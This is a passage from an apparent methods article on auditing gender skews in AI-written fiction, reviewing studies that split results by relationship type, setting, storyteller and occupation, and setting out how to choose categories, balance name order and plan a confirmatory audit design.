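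Age may not be the cause, because only the communal prompts use the same relationships at every age. In the authority prompts, the young characters include a class monitor and a classmate, the middle-aged ones a school principal and a veteran teacher, and the old ones a village chief and a council member. The gap of −13.1 could therefore come from how the models cast principals and managers rather than from middle age. Separating the two effects would require running the same roles at all three ages.

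Status is also hard to compare across relationship types, because only the authority prompts specify a difference in rank and the judge models get a differently worded question for each type. Even so, the judge models often ranked one character above the other in communal and market stories. When Xu and Wang kept only the stories where at least two of the three judge models agreed, GPT-4o and Gemini gave women the higher status more often, including in types without a built-in hierarchy. Phi-4 and the smaller Qwen model gave men the higher status more often. However, the judge models sometimes disagreed about which gender a model gave higher status to.

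The warmth ratio leans towards women at every age, but far more for old characters than for young ones, so the average shows the correct direction but misstates the size of the skew. Five of the six models described women in warmer terms overall, while Gemini described men in warmer terms, most strongly in equality and market stories. In communal stories, many female characters got personality words only about warmth, not competence.

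### Main characters, where the average is fair

Women are the main character more often than men in all three age groups. Converted into shares, the scores put women in this role in about 63% of the stories about young people, 66% of those about middle-aged people and 67% of those about old people. The skew is in the same direction for all six models overall and for most of the results by relationship type. Saying that women are the main character in roughly two thirds of these stories is therefore reasonably accurate for every age group, though the share varies by model and by judge model.

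The meaning of the average is less clear. In a conflict story, the judge model has to identify who contributed more to settling the conflict or took the first step. Suppose Noah starts a quarrel, gets most of the dialogue and storms out, and Emma goes after him to make peace. Emma would probably count as the main character. Xu and Wang call a negative gap female-favouring, but part of it may reflect the stereotype that women smooth things over. Comparing conflict stories with cooperation stories might help show whether it does, but the published results combine them.

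### Pairs of the same gender

Any two characters will differ somewhat, whatever their gender. To measure how much, Xu and Wang had the four open models (both Qwens, Phi-4 and Janus) write stories about two women and stories about two men, using selected equality and market scenarios. A same-gender pair has no male-minus-female score, so the comparison uses the absolute difference within each pair.

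| Difference within the pair | Man and woman | Two women | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth ratio, points | 25.3 | 28.7 | 24.8 |
| Stories with unequal status | 45.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Stories with one main character | 66.8% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| Sentences as subject | 2.31 | 1.54 | 1.66 |
| Emotion words | 16.9 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Positive sentences, points | 25.6 | 15.7 | 17.2 |

When both characters are women or both are men, one of them is still the main character in about two thirds of the stories, and one has the higher status in about half. These same-gender pairs are the control, and they show how often the models single out one character at all. They don't undermine the finding that women are usually the main character in mixed pairs, because that finding comes from the signed gap, which measures which gender the models single out.

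Only three metrics clearly exceed the same-gender baseline: sentences as subject, emotion words and positive sentences. Xu and Wang conclude that mixed pairs amplify differences in agency and emotion. That may be right, but these are also the three metrics that rely on a grammar parser to match sentences to characters by name. In a story about two women, "she" is ambiguous, so a model may repeat their names more often than in a story about a man and a woman. That alone could change all three measures. Counting sentences with pronouns as well as names would help test this explanation.

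The control also leaves out communal stories, where Phi-4 had its largest gap. The standard deviations published with it measure differences between judge models, so they don't show how much the results would vary with another batch of stories.

### Text-only prompts and blank pictures

Because GENRES prompts include a picture, Xu and Wang checked whether the pictures caused the gaps. They reran the prompts without a picture and then with a blank one. In both conditions, every model still made women the main character more often than men, so the text alone can produce that skew.

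Other results changed more when the pictures were removed or replaced with blank ones. With a blank picture, the status gap favoured men in all six models, including GPT-4o, where it went from −13.1 to +1.1 points. GPT-4o's average gap in positive sentences barely changed, from −4.09 points with the normal pictures to −3.66 without a picture and −4.24 with a blank one. Phi-4's went from −0.01 to −0.91 without a picture and +3.97 with a blank one, so its near-zero average depends on the kind of input as well as the mix of relationship types. The published controls don't split this metric by relationship type, so they can't show whether the communal gap persists without pictures.

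Janus scored exactly zero on all three parser-based metrics when the picture was blank. The software probably found no usable sentences, so those zeros are not evidence of perfect balance.

### Instructions to be fair

Xu and Wang also tried two ways of reducing the gaps. In one, they instructed the model to let both characters make decisions, show varied emotions and have strengths and limitations. In the other, a judge model criticised each story and the original model revised it, for up to three rounds.

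The instruction narrowed GPT-4o's status gap from −13.1 to −7.2 points and Janus's warmth gap from −7.9 to −5.3. It was less effective at improving sentence tone. GPT-4o's gap in positive sentences shrank from −4.09 to −3.05 points, but the smaller Qwen model's grew from −1.27 to −2.78.

For Phi-4, the average gap in positive sentences was −0.01 points before, −0.04 with the instruction and −0.10 with the revisions. These averages can't show whether either method helped, because Phi-4's communal gap could have vanished or doubled without changing them if the gaps in the other types had offset the change.

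## What other story audits found when they split their results

In GENRES, some gaps changed direction from one relationship type to another, and others kept the same direction throughout. Other audits have found both patterns, though most split their results by setting, storyteller or occupation, which overlap only partly with relationship type.

### Star students and subordinates at work

The clearest reversal comes from models that are no longer current. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 500,000 very short stories collected between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, with 15 set in classrooms, 15 at work and 20 between romantic partners, friends or siblings. Each scenario had two versions. In the neutral one, no character has power over another, as when two partners go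 on a date. In the other, one character is dominant and the other subordinate, as when a star student mentors a struggling one, a doctor treats a patient, or one partner pays the bill. The prompts never mentioned gender, so the researchers inferred it from pronouns, titles and words like "mother".

In the neutral stories, the median ratio of women's share of the characters to their share of the US population was 1.07, close to parity. If half the population is female, 53.5% of the characters were women, a signed gap of −7 points. An auditor who looked only at these stories would have reported a slight lean towards women.

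For the stories with unequal roles, Shieh and colleagues used a subordination ratio:

$$R=\frac{p(\text{group}\mid\text{subordinate})}{p(\text{group}\mid\text{dominant})}$$

The ratio is a group's share of the subordinate roles divided by its share of the dominant roles. A ratio above 1 means the group's characters more often need help than give it, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite.

The man was dominant in 9,483 of 14,282 stories (66.4%) about straight couples with unequal finances. Women therefore had 66.4% of the subordinate roles and 33.6% of the dominant ones, a ratio of 66.4 / 33.6 = 1.98. For the dominant role, the signed gap (men's share minus women's) is 66.4 − 33.6 = +32.8 points. When every pair has one man and one woman, the ratio and the gap can each be calculated from the other.

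Across all the stories with unequal roles, women were mostly the star student in classrooms and mostly the subordinate at work. Neither pattern was visible in the neutral stories, where the researchers could only count how often women appeared.

Shieh and colleagues, who estimated race from first names, found a median ratio of 0.25 for White women in classroom stories. White women's share of the star students was four times their share of the struggling ones. This result applies only to White women. In workplace stories, White men were dominant in all five models, with a median ratio of 0.69.

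Individual names show how much the results for women depend on which women the stories are about. Stories with unequal roles have one dominant and one subordinate character, so dividing a name's subordinate appearances by its dominant ones gives its ratio:

| Name | Classroom | Work | Partners, friends and siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah (mostly White) | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| John (mostly White) | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
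| Maria (mostly Latina) | 37.3 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Juan (mostly Latino) | 184 | 186 to 0 | 8.4 |

Sarah and John have almost the same ratio in classrooms, but John is far more often dominant at work. Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times. If one pools Sarah and Maria, their classroom ratio is 19,519 / 11,289 = 1.7, which suggests that women struggle at school. Yet Sarah, by far the more common star of the two, has a ratio of 0.54. A breakdown by setting can therefore hide a reversal by race, just as an overall average can hide a reversal by setting. (Juan's ratio at work has no finite value, because no story gave him the dominant role. Ratios become unstable when one of the counts is very small.)

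There may be another split within the stories about partners, friends and siblings. White women were dominant in most models, with a median ratio of 0.73, but men had more power in the stories about couples and money. The two results cover different sets of characters, so they don't prove a reversal, but they are a reason not to treat "personal relationships" as one category.

It is also unclear how much of the reversal between school and work comes from the relationship itself. A star student and a struggling classmate are peers, while the work stories pair a doctor with a patient or a social worker with a client. The work prompts change the characters' occupations as well as the balance of power, and a model might tend to make doctors male in any kind of story.

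### Bedtime stories in 35 countries

The direction was much steadier in the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues published in November 2026, with five stories for each combination of model, country, storyteller and child. The pooled skew ran the same way for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries, but its size varied a good deal:

| Sons' stories compared with daughters' | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
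|---|---|---|
| Agency words, by storyteller | +5.8% (aunt) | +10.8% (uncle) |
| Agency words, by country | +0.4% (Philippines) | +16.4% (Iran) |
| Communion words, by storyteller | −5.0% (family doctor) | −10.1% (father) |
| Communion words, by country | −1.6% (India) | −12.7% (Japan) |

The Philippines counts as one of the 35 countries with the expected direction, but a difference of 0.4% is hardly a skew at all.

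Sociability words, from a separate dictionary, depended more on the storyteller's gender. Muthukumarana and colleagues compared matched pairs such as mother and father or aunt and uncle. Sons got 11.4% fewer sociability words than daughters when a woman told the story, and 18.1% fewer when a man told it. The same comparison showed no clear effect of the storyteller's gender on agency or communion. An average over storytellers therefore gives the right direction for all three measures but understates the sociability gap in stories told by men.

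When the results were split by model and country, the direction of the gap sometimes reversed. Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, because there are 560 combinations of model and country, each with at most 60 stories for sons and 60 for daughters. The direction could also vary in larger batches. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote up to 420 stories for each gender in each of the five rounds, and its agency gap ranged from about −2% to +3%. Its communion gap was negative in all five rounds.

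Combining the two measures into one score hides a different kind of variation. Muthukumarana and colleagues estimate that the ratio of agency to communion words is about 8% higher in sons' stories for GPT-4.1 and 10% higher for Google's Gemma 3 12B. These similar results have different causes. GPT-4.1 gave sons 6% fewer communion words and almost the same number of agency words, while Gemma gave them 10% more agency words and almost the same number of communion words. A parent who wanted warmer stories for a son would have a reason to prefer Gemma.

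This is good evidence that the skew doesn't depend much on who tells the story. It is weaker evidence about relationship types, because the categories specify the storyteller and the family's origins but not how the characters are related. A father's bedtime story could be about two friends, a queen and her servant, or a lonely fox.

### Who is right in a quarrel

Two studies of conflicts let us look more closely at relationships, although they asked models for verdicts or advice instead of fiction. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, presented 13 models with 29 quarrels between spouses and asked which spouse was right. In one, a spouse wants to invite friends over and the other says they don't have time to host. The researchers used men's, women's and gender-neutral names, and swapped them between the two sides.

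Their bias score for a woman and a man runs from −2 to 2. If a model sides with the woman in a share $q$ of the quarrels, averaged over both orders of the names, the score $B$ and the signed gap $D$ are

$$B=4q-2,\qquad D=(1-q)-q=-\frac{B}{2}$$

Converted this way, the average gaps across the 13 models are:

| Topic | Number of quarrels | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2 | −17 points |
| Money | 5 | −18 points |
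| General household | 1 | −22 points |
| Sex | 6 | −24 points |
| Chores | 4 | −31 points |
| Decisions about children | 4 | −31 points |
| Childcare | 4 | −34 points |
| Friends | 3 | −43 points |

A gap of −43 means the models sided with the woman about 71% of the time. No model favoured the man on any topic. Of the 104 combinations of model and topic, 92 favoured the woman and 12 showed no gap.

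Still, a single figure per model would be misleading. Llama 2 13B has an overall gap of −12 points, which looks like a mild preference for women, but about 70% of that gap comes from the 5 quarrels, out of 29, that are about money. The gap is −51 points in those quarrels and exactly zero in five of the eight topics.

The size of the gap on each topic depends heavily on which quarrels are used. Levy and colleagues repeated the test on nine models with 80 quarrels written by GPT-4, ten per topic. Women again came out ahead overall in every model, but GPT-4o's gap went from −15 to −61 points on chores and from −53 to −36 on friends. The direction of the overall gap for married couples therefore seems reliable, but the ranking of topics doesn't seem to be.

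The models also tended to side with the spouse in the traditionally female role, even when that spouse had a man's name. One such role was the spouse whose partner insists that they stay at home with the children. Part of the apparent preference for women may therefore be a preference for a role, which is why swapping the names matters.

Levy and colleagues warn that business settings might give different results. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested conflicts both inside and outside close relationships. Their benchmark has 1,298 posts in which the writer describes their own bad behaviour, such as taking money from a shared project or claiming a colleague's work. Each post has one version that begins "I am a man" and another that begins "I am a woman". Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, replied to both, and a judge model scored the replies. These are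 the average signed gaps:

| What the judge model scored | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the full blame on the writer | +23 points | +6 points |
| Share of the reply that corrects or accuses | +14 points | +9 points |
| Severity rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |

The models were harsher on men in both kinds of conflict, which fits the earlier results for married couples. But the gap was much smaller in public conflicts than in intimate ones. GPT-5.4's gap for full blame was +22.3 points in intimate conflicts and +2.6 in public ones. The average severity gap nearly disappeared in public conflicts, where three of the ten models rated women's behaviour as very slightly more severe than men's.

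The relationship may not be the only reason for this drop. In the intimate posts, a man wrongs his girlfriend or a woman wrongs her boyfriend, so both genders change between the two versions. In the public posts, only the writer's gender changes, and the other person's gender is not given. A model that reacts to the victim's gender would therefore show a larger gap in the intimate posts, even if it treated all relationships alike. The public posts would also have to specify the other person's gender to separate the two explanations.

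A model's verdict also doesn't predict what it will write in a story. A model could side with the wife in a quarrel about money and still write romances in which the husband pays.

### Women in most jobs, in the usual order

Stereotypes can persist even when most categories skew in the same direction as the overall result. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Chen, Zhan and colleagues asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character with a given job. They ran 75 separate conversations per model for each of 106 occupations and inferred the main character's gender from the name.

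Women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of a model's main characters, a signed gap of about −30 to −60 points. They were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only 5. Within each model, women passed 80% in more than half of the occupations, so the 35 are probably those where this held for every model. Women were the main characters in most stories even for some jobs that people see as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer.

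Yet the occupations ranked in a familiar order by their share of men. Suppose a model moves every job 30 percentage points towards women. A job that was 80% men becomes 50% men, and one that was 40% men becomes 10% men. The first job still has a larger share of men than the second.

Chen and colleagues compared the rankings of occupations using Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Between GPT-4o's stories and people's ratings of how male each job seems, tau was 0.57, which means that about 78% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. Between the stories and the actual US workforce, tau was slightly lower, at 0.54. All ten models matched the ratings more closely than they matched the workforce, though part of that difference could come from the workforce statistics, which sometimes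 combine jobs that the ratings keep separate.

The overall lean towards women seems to be fairly new. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, made the main character a man in 82% of its stories. Chen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the later training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. But GPT-2 XL differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether that training is the cause. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) offers better evidence because it compares one model, OLMo 3, before and after each stage of that training. The later stages raised the share of women across occupations, but the base model's stereotypes persisted.

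A smaller study found a similar pattern. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) asked ChatGPT for stories about a day in the life of people in 66 occupations. According to Finkley and colleagues' summary, women were overrepresented in stereotypically female fields and in some stereotypically male ones.

Not every occupation study finds a large gender skew. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found that the shares of men and women across 25 occupations differed by only about 2%. But even after the paper's bias-reduction method, one model, GPT-4 Turbo, gave women more stories in 17 of the 25 occupations and men more in none.

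With the same method, Claude produced exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men in 21 of the 25 occupations. If each character's gender were an independent coin toss, we would expect an exact tie in only about 4 of the 25 (16%). Something in the procedure must have evened out the numbers, so the balance may not hold when users ask for one story at a time.

### The same models on other tasks

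Audits can also split results by type of writing. Lum and colleagues, who found that the least-skewed model depended on the task, wanted to know whether short, artificial bias tests predict how a model behaves in real use. One such artificial test checks whether a model takes "he" to mean the physician or the secretary in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Lum and colleagues call their own approach RUTEd, short for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

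They compared three such tests with the bedtime stories, character sketches and English exercises. For each, they calculated skew, neutrality and a stereotype score, which is positive when the results match the gender that people usually associate with an occupation. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one had the least bias on the short tests by all three measures. On the writing tasks, it had the least bias in only two of nine comparisons, which were skew in bedtime stories and neutrality in the English exercises. Picking a model at random would have identified the least biased one in three of the nine comparisons on average.

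Lum and colleagues also tested four Flan-PaLM models from Google, which showed a similar lack of agreement. Seven old models from two families are limited evidence for a general rule, and chance can change the order of models with similar scores.

Models can change rank between tasks even when the direction of the skew stays the same. Two models could both favour boys in bedtime stories and in English exercises, with one more skewed in the stories and the other more skewed in the exercises. Someone who only needs to know whether boys get more roles could then generalise from one task to the other, but someone choosing between the models could not.

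### Why some skews reverse and others don't

Each category's gap can be written as the average plus a deviation:

$$d_k=D+e_k$$

The direction reverses in category $k$ only if the deviation $e_k$ has the opposite sign to the average $D$ and is larger in magnitude. Categories can therefore differ a lot without any reversal if the average is far enough from zero. In the job stories of Chen and colleagues, the average was about −30 points or lower, so an occupation had to be at least 30 points more male than average before men had most of its stories. As a result, few occupations reversed, even though their order followed stereotypes. In the bedtime stories, the average difference was much smaller, but the difference also varied less between storytellers.

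This explains what a reversal requires, but not which categories will have large deviations. Deviations may be large when a split changes which gender is stereotypically in charge. School and work differ in that respect, but stories from an aunt and stories from a grandmother don't obviously differ. The quarrels also fit this idea, since every topic in the study by Levy and colleagues concerned a married couple at home.

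The idea has exceptions. The hiring study by Hoffstedde and colleagues included both nurses and finance managers, jobs with opposite stereotypes, and the models preferred women for both by similar amounts. In GENRES, Phi-4's gap in positive sentences changed direction between communal stories and the other types, while GPT-4o's did not. Both models had the same prompts, so the categories alone can't explain that difference.

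The studies also differ too much to compare cleanly. Shieh and colleagues tested models from 2023 and counted who held which role, while Muthukumarana and colleagues mostly tested later models and counted words. Either difference could explain why the skew reversed in one study and kept the same direction in the other. A direct test would be to run the public classroom and workplace prompts from *Laissez-Faire Harms* on the models that wrote the bedtime stories.

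## Choosing the relationship categories and writing the prompts

Each of these audits used its own categories, which is one reason their results are hard to compare. The categories chosen for a new audit determine which skews its results can show, and they are much easier to change before the prompts are written than afterwards.

### Starting from the use

The best starting point is how people will use the stories and what could go wrong. The publisher of a romance app may need to separate new couples, married couples and former couples, and has little use for a category of landlords and tenants. A firm that writes training scenarios for managers needs a category for bosses and employees. An auditor worried that readers rarely see women in charge needs relationships in which one character is in charge, and a way to record which character that is.

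Researchers with no particular product in mind can start from a theory, such as Fiske's four types, or from settings, such as the school, work and love of Shieh and colleagues. They can also simply list concrete pairs. The same pair can end up in very different company:

| Pair | Fiske's types | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and patient | Market pricing or authority ranking | Work |
| Therapist and client | Market pricing | Work |
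| Senior and junior hospital doctor | Authority ranking | Work |
| Student who pays another student for help | Market pricing | School |
| Couple | Communal sharing | Love |

A doctor sells a service, which suggests market pricing, and Xu and Wang put therapists and lawyers with their clients in that category. But a doctor also gives instructions the patient is supposed to follow, which suggests authority ranking. Shieh and colleagues put doctors and patients under work, along with nurses and patients, chief executives and new employees, and a cashier who catches a customer stealing. If a model usually makes the doctor a man, that skew raises the figure for work in Shieh and colleagues' scheme, and for market pricing or authority ranking in Xu and Wang's.

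A broad type can also hide opposite skews by averaging them. In the US labour statistics that Shieh and colleagues list, women are 29.2% of chief executives and 71.8% of cashiers. If a model copied those shares exactly, the signed gap would be 70.8 − 29.2 = +41.6 points for chief executives and 28.2 − 71.8 = −43.6 points for cashiers. With equal numbers of stories about each job, the two gaps would average −1.0 points, and "work" would look balanced.

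Fiske's types would separate those two pairs, because a chief executive outranks a new employee while a cashier and a customer are buying and selling. But they would still put a head surgeon with a junior surgeon and a head nurse with a junior nurse in the same category, authority ranking, even though a model may well make the surgeons mostly men and the nurses mostly women.

Theory is still useful because it gives a short list of categories that covers most of social life and suggests where rank should matter. Categories based on settings are easier to recognise and closer to how people ask for stories. Concrete pairs, such as lawyer and client, are the least open to dispute, but there are hundreds of them, and a result for one pair may not apply to others.

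A sensible compromise is to write the prompts for specific pairs, record the pair for every story, and group the pairs into broader types for the main results. With that record, anyone can easily regroup the stories or split a broad type later. The published GENRES results for communal stories can't be split this way because they combine couples with relatives and friends.

### Relationship and role

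"Boss and employee" doesn't specify whether the man or the woman is the boss, so the model chooses. It can treat men and women differently when it assigns the roles, and again when it writes the characters. Suppose bosses make eight decisions per story and employees make two, whatever their gender, and men are the boss in 75% of stories. Men then average 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 decisions and women average 3.5, a gap of +3 that comes entirely from how the model assigns the roles.

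Now suppose the model casts men and women as the boss equally often, but male bosses make nine decisions and female bosses seven, while employees of either gender still make two. Men then average 5.5 decisions and women 4.5, and this gap of +1 comes entirely from how the model writes bosses.

Two versions of the prompt can separate these effects. An open version might read:

> Write a story of about 300 words about Emma and Noah. One is the manager and the other is the employee. They disagree about whether to delay a product launch.

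The fixed version replaces the second sentence with "Emma is the manager and Noah is the employee" in half of the stories and swaps the names in the other half. This measures how the model writes each character once the role is set, while the open version measures which role the model gives each character.

Comparing male and female bosses within the open stories is a poor substitute for the fixed version. If the model tends to make women the boss in friendly scenarios and men the boss in hostile ones, its female bosses will seem kinder even if it would write a man the same way in the same scenario.

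Couples and teammates have no such roles to assign, but one character can still have more power. Shieh and colleagues wrote prompts for partners, friends and siblings that cover three kinds of power: paying the bill, telling the other person what to do, and teaching them something. A model might have men pay and women give instructions about chores, so it helps to record both who has power and what kind.

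Those prompts also vary more than power. The neutral versions for school and work describe a single character, such as a doctor on an overtime shift, while the unequal versions describe two. A difference in their scores could therefore come from the unequal power or from the second character. For the doctor and patient prompt, two doctors sharing a shift would be a better neutral comparison.

### Naming the relationship or leaving it open

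When the prompt names the relationship, the auditor knows the category of every story and can give each category the same number of stories. But this also makes the stories somewhat artificial. For example, Xu and Wang request "a positive and uplifting tone" in their prompt for cooperation scenarios. This instruction applies to both characters equally, but if nearly every sentence is positive, there is little room for a gap in positive sentences between them.

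The alternative is to let the model choose the relationship and to classify the stories afterwards. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) came close to this in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*. Their basic two-character prompt gave only the characters and one of 87 locations, such as a school, and asked for a realistic story of up to ten sentences.

The study was designed to leave the model free, but most of the resulting stories were pleasant, with characters who helped each other or settled their differences. The model rarely wrote other kinds of story without being asked, so Pan and colleagues added one version of the prompt that asked for good and bad experiences and another that asked for difficulties and conflict.

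A larger sample helps with rare categories, but only up to a point. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 open-ended stories from 23 models in ten languages, or about 2,800 for each combination of model and language. If 2% of them were about a boss and an employee, each combination would have fewer than 60 such stories. The useful sample shrinks further if the prompt also leaves gender open. In the animal stories of Finkley and colleagues, more than half of the animals had no gender.

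A more serious problem is that the model's output then defines the categories. Suppose a model writes 200 office stories and makes the senior person a man in 100 and a woman in 100. Its male bosses give orders in 80 of their stories and its female bosses in 40. A classifier that labels a story "superior and subordinate" when somebody gives orders, and "teammates" otherwise, would produce this:

| Label | Senior man | Senior woman | Signed gap |
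|---|---|---|---|
| Superior and subordinate | 80 | 40 | +33 points |
| Teammates | 20 | 60 | −50 points |
| All stories | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The model cast men and women evenly in senior roles, but the breakdown suggests that it favours men in one kind of relationship and women in the other. The male bosses do give more orders, and the table wrongly shows this as a difference in casting. Sorting the stories by the relationship each prompt requested avoids this problem, even if some stories stray from the request.

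For most audits, the main comparison should use prompts that name the relationship. The auditor can then run a smaller batch of open prompts, preferably modelled on what real users type, to see whether the skew also appears without the artificial wording. These prompts also show how common each relationship is in ordinary use, which the auditor needs to know to weight the categories.

### What to record: the example of CroCoSyn

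*CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026) is a useful example of record-keeping. It contains 25,920 film synopses in English and French, generated by two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts set the genre and, in two thirds of cases, the protagonist's gender, but not the relationships. Llama 3 then listed the characters in each synopsis, with their gender, occupation and role in the plot, and the relationships between them, each with a source, a target and a type.

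In one action film, Louis XV recruits a spy named Colette to infiltrate the circle of a cardinal who is plotting against him. She is drawn to the cardinal's nephew and gets help from her ally Pierre. The record lists five ties:

| Source | Target | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Colette | Louis XV | Employer |
| Colette | Cardinal | Enemy |
| Colette | Nephew | Romantic |
| Colette | Pierre | Friend |
| Cardinal | Nephew | Family |

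The list shows that genre is a poor stand-in for relationship type, because this action film contains a romance, a friendship and a working relationship. An auditor would have to count relationships instead of stories, bearing in mind that relationships from the same story are not independent.

Read from source to target, the first row seems to make Colette the king's employer, which is backwards and could mislead anyone studying who is in charge. "Family" doesn't show that one man is the other's uncle, and no row links the cardinal to the king he wants to overthrow. Separate fields for each character's role, such as "employer: Louis XV" and "employee: Colette", would prevent the first two problems.

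The prompt that Escouflaire gives for this synopsis specifies a male protagonist, but Colette is a woman. Either the model didn't follow the instruction or the paper pairs the synopsis with the wrong prompt. Recording what the prompt specified separately from what the story contains makes such mismatches easy to find.

### How quickly the factors multiply

Four relationship types, three age groups, two kinds of plot (conflict and cooperation) and five genres make 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 categories. With 1,200 stories, each relationship type gets 300, but each full combination gets only ten. The bedtime-story study by Muthukumarana and colleagues needed 16 × 35 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 67,200 stories to get five for each combination of model, country, storyteller and child. Adding conflict and cooperation would have doubled the number of stories.

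CroCoSyn goes further, with exactly one synopsis for each of the 25,920 combinations of its ten factors. That is enough to compare genres, which have 5,184 synopses each, or even narrower groups such as the 1,728 romances with a requested female protagonist. But you can learn almost nothing about a particular combination of all ten factors from a single synopsis.

The problem is worse with data someone else collected. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women. Of those women, 620 were over 80, and only six of the 620 were Hispanic. Analysts often drop such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, which hides any harm to them. An auditor of AI-generated fiction can generate more stories, though each new category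 also needs new scenarios.

You don't need to report every factor that could affect the result. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to handle the factors you don't report: let them vary as they do in real use, hold them constant, or include a range of values. Making every character 35 years old holds age constant and requires fewer stories, but it would miss a skew that appears only in stories about old people.

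Including a range of plots works best when the mix is the same in every relationship category. Suppose women are 30 points more likely than men to settle a conflict, cooperation stories show no gap, and the relationship makes no difference. If 80% of the boss stories and 20% of the couple stories involve conflict, the gaps are −24 and −6 points, and the 18-point difference comes entirely from the plots. If half the stories in each category involved conflict and half involved cooperation, both gaps would be −15 points.

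### Names, order and scenarios

The order of the names can also skew the results. Suppose a model makes the first-named character the boss in 70% of stories, regardless of gender. If the prompt always names the man first, the audit finds a gap of +40 points that comes entirely from the name order. If each name comes first in exactly half of the stories, the effect cancels out.

A coin toss for every prompt is less reliable than strict alternation, because it might put the man first in 55 of 100 stories, which would still leave a gap of +4. The order of the two roles in the prompt should alternate too, because a model may give the first role to the first name.

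Each gender needs several names because names suggest more than gender, as the contrast between Sarah and Maria in the classroom stories showed. Xu and Wang list 15 names for each gender, but Amelia appears twice, which leaves 14 girls' names. The names don't need to be paired in every possible combination. Pan and colleagues made five pairs from five male and five female descriptors and generated 20 stories per pair at each of 87 locations, for a total of 8,700. Using all 25 possible pairs would have required 43,500 stories.

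Using several scenarios matters even more. If every story about a couple concerns a move for one partner's job, the results apply to that situation, not to couples in general. Generating another thousand stories from the same prompt wouldn't fix this. Some pairs of two women and some of two men are also worth adding as a control, as in GENRES.

### Writing the plan down first

Four relationship types form six pairs. Comparing each pair on eight metrics, like those in GENRES, makes 48 comparisons, or 144 if the auditor does this separately for each of three age groups. Some differences will look striking by chance, and an auditor who has already seen the results can easily believe they had expected those differences.

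Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test clear hypotheses under carefully controlled conditions, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns worth testing. They consider most well-known evaluations of this kind exploratory. An exploratory evaluation is acceptable as long as the report describes it as exploratory.

A short, dated document is enough for most audits. It should define the categories, settle borderline cases such as doctor and patient, specify the main measure and the main comparison, and state how unusable stories will be handled. Muthukumarana and colleagues left one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, out of their averages across models because it produced so few usable stories. Such a decision is more convincing if the rule was written beforehand.

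The report should include patterns found later and label them "exploratory". They are unusually easy to test because the auditor can write new scenarios and generate more stories, while a medical researcher may wait years for more patients.

### A complete design

Suppose the publisher of a fiction app for adults wants to know whether its model puts men in charge in some relationships and women in others. The plan below follows the choices listed by Barocas and colleagues. Their list was written for systems that work better for some people than for others, such as face recognition, and excludes stereotyping, but the choices also work well here.

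| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Goal | Test whether the gap in who takes decisions differs between couples and superiors with subordinates |
| Who runs it | The publisher's staff, with an outsider who reviews the categories before any results exist |
| When | Before launch, and again whenever the model changes |
| What they test | The whole app, including its hidden instructions to the model |
| Where | Test prompts, plus 200 open requests like those of real users |
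| Factors and groups | Gender and four relationship types, with two concrete pairs per type |
| Other factors | Equal shares of conflict and cooperation, and of work and other settings; all characters in their thirties; genre left open |
| Data | New prompts with 32 scenarios, four for each concrete pair |
| Measure | Share of stories in which the man makes the deciding choice, minus the share in which the woman does; stories with no clear decider stay in the total |
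| Analysis | A gap with its uncertainty for each type, one main comparison, and everything else exploratory |
| Openness | Publish the plan, prompts, stories and labels |

These are the eight concrete pairs:

| Relationship type | At work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Couple | Couple who run a café | Couple planning a move |
| Equals | Two designers on one project | Neighbours who share a garden plot |
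| Buyer and seller | Client and consultant | Buyer and seller of a used piano |
| Superior and subordinate | Manager and employee | Captain and player in an amateur quiz team |

Each of the 32 scenarios gets ten pairs of one male and one female name, in both orders, which makes 640 stories, or 160 per relationship type. Five pairs of female names and five pairs of male names per scenario add 320. The 16 scenarios with unequal or different roles also need the fixed version of the prompt, with ten name pairs and each gender in each role, which adds another 320. The 200 open requests bring the total to 1,480 stories.

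Whether 160 stories per type are enough depends on the size of the gap the publisher wants to detect and how similar the stories from one scenario are. The design can't show anything about older characters.

### Would another scheme give another answer?

One can object that any set of categories is arbitrary, and that a different set might have led to a different conclusion. That is sometimes true, but an auditor can check by sorting the same stories in a second way. In this design, each relationship type includes one pair at work and one outside it, so the second scheme needs no new stories. Suppose, leaving chance aside, that the gaps for two of the types are:

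| Relationship type | At work | Outside work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple | +18 | −22 | −2 |
| Superior and subordinate | +22 | −18 | +2 |

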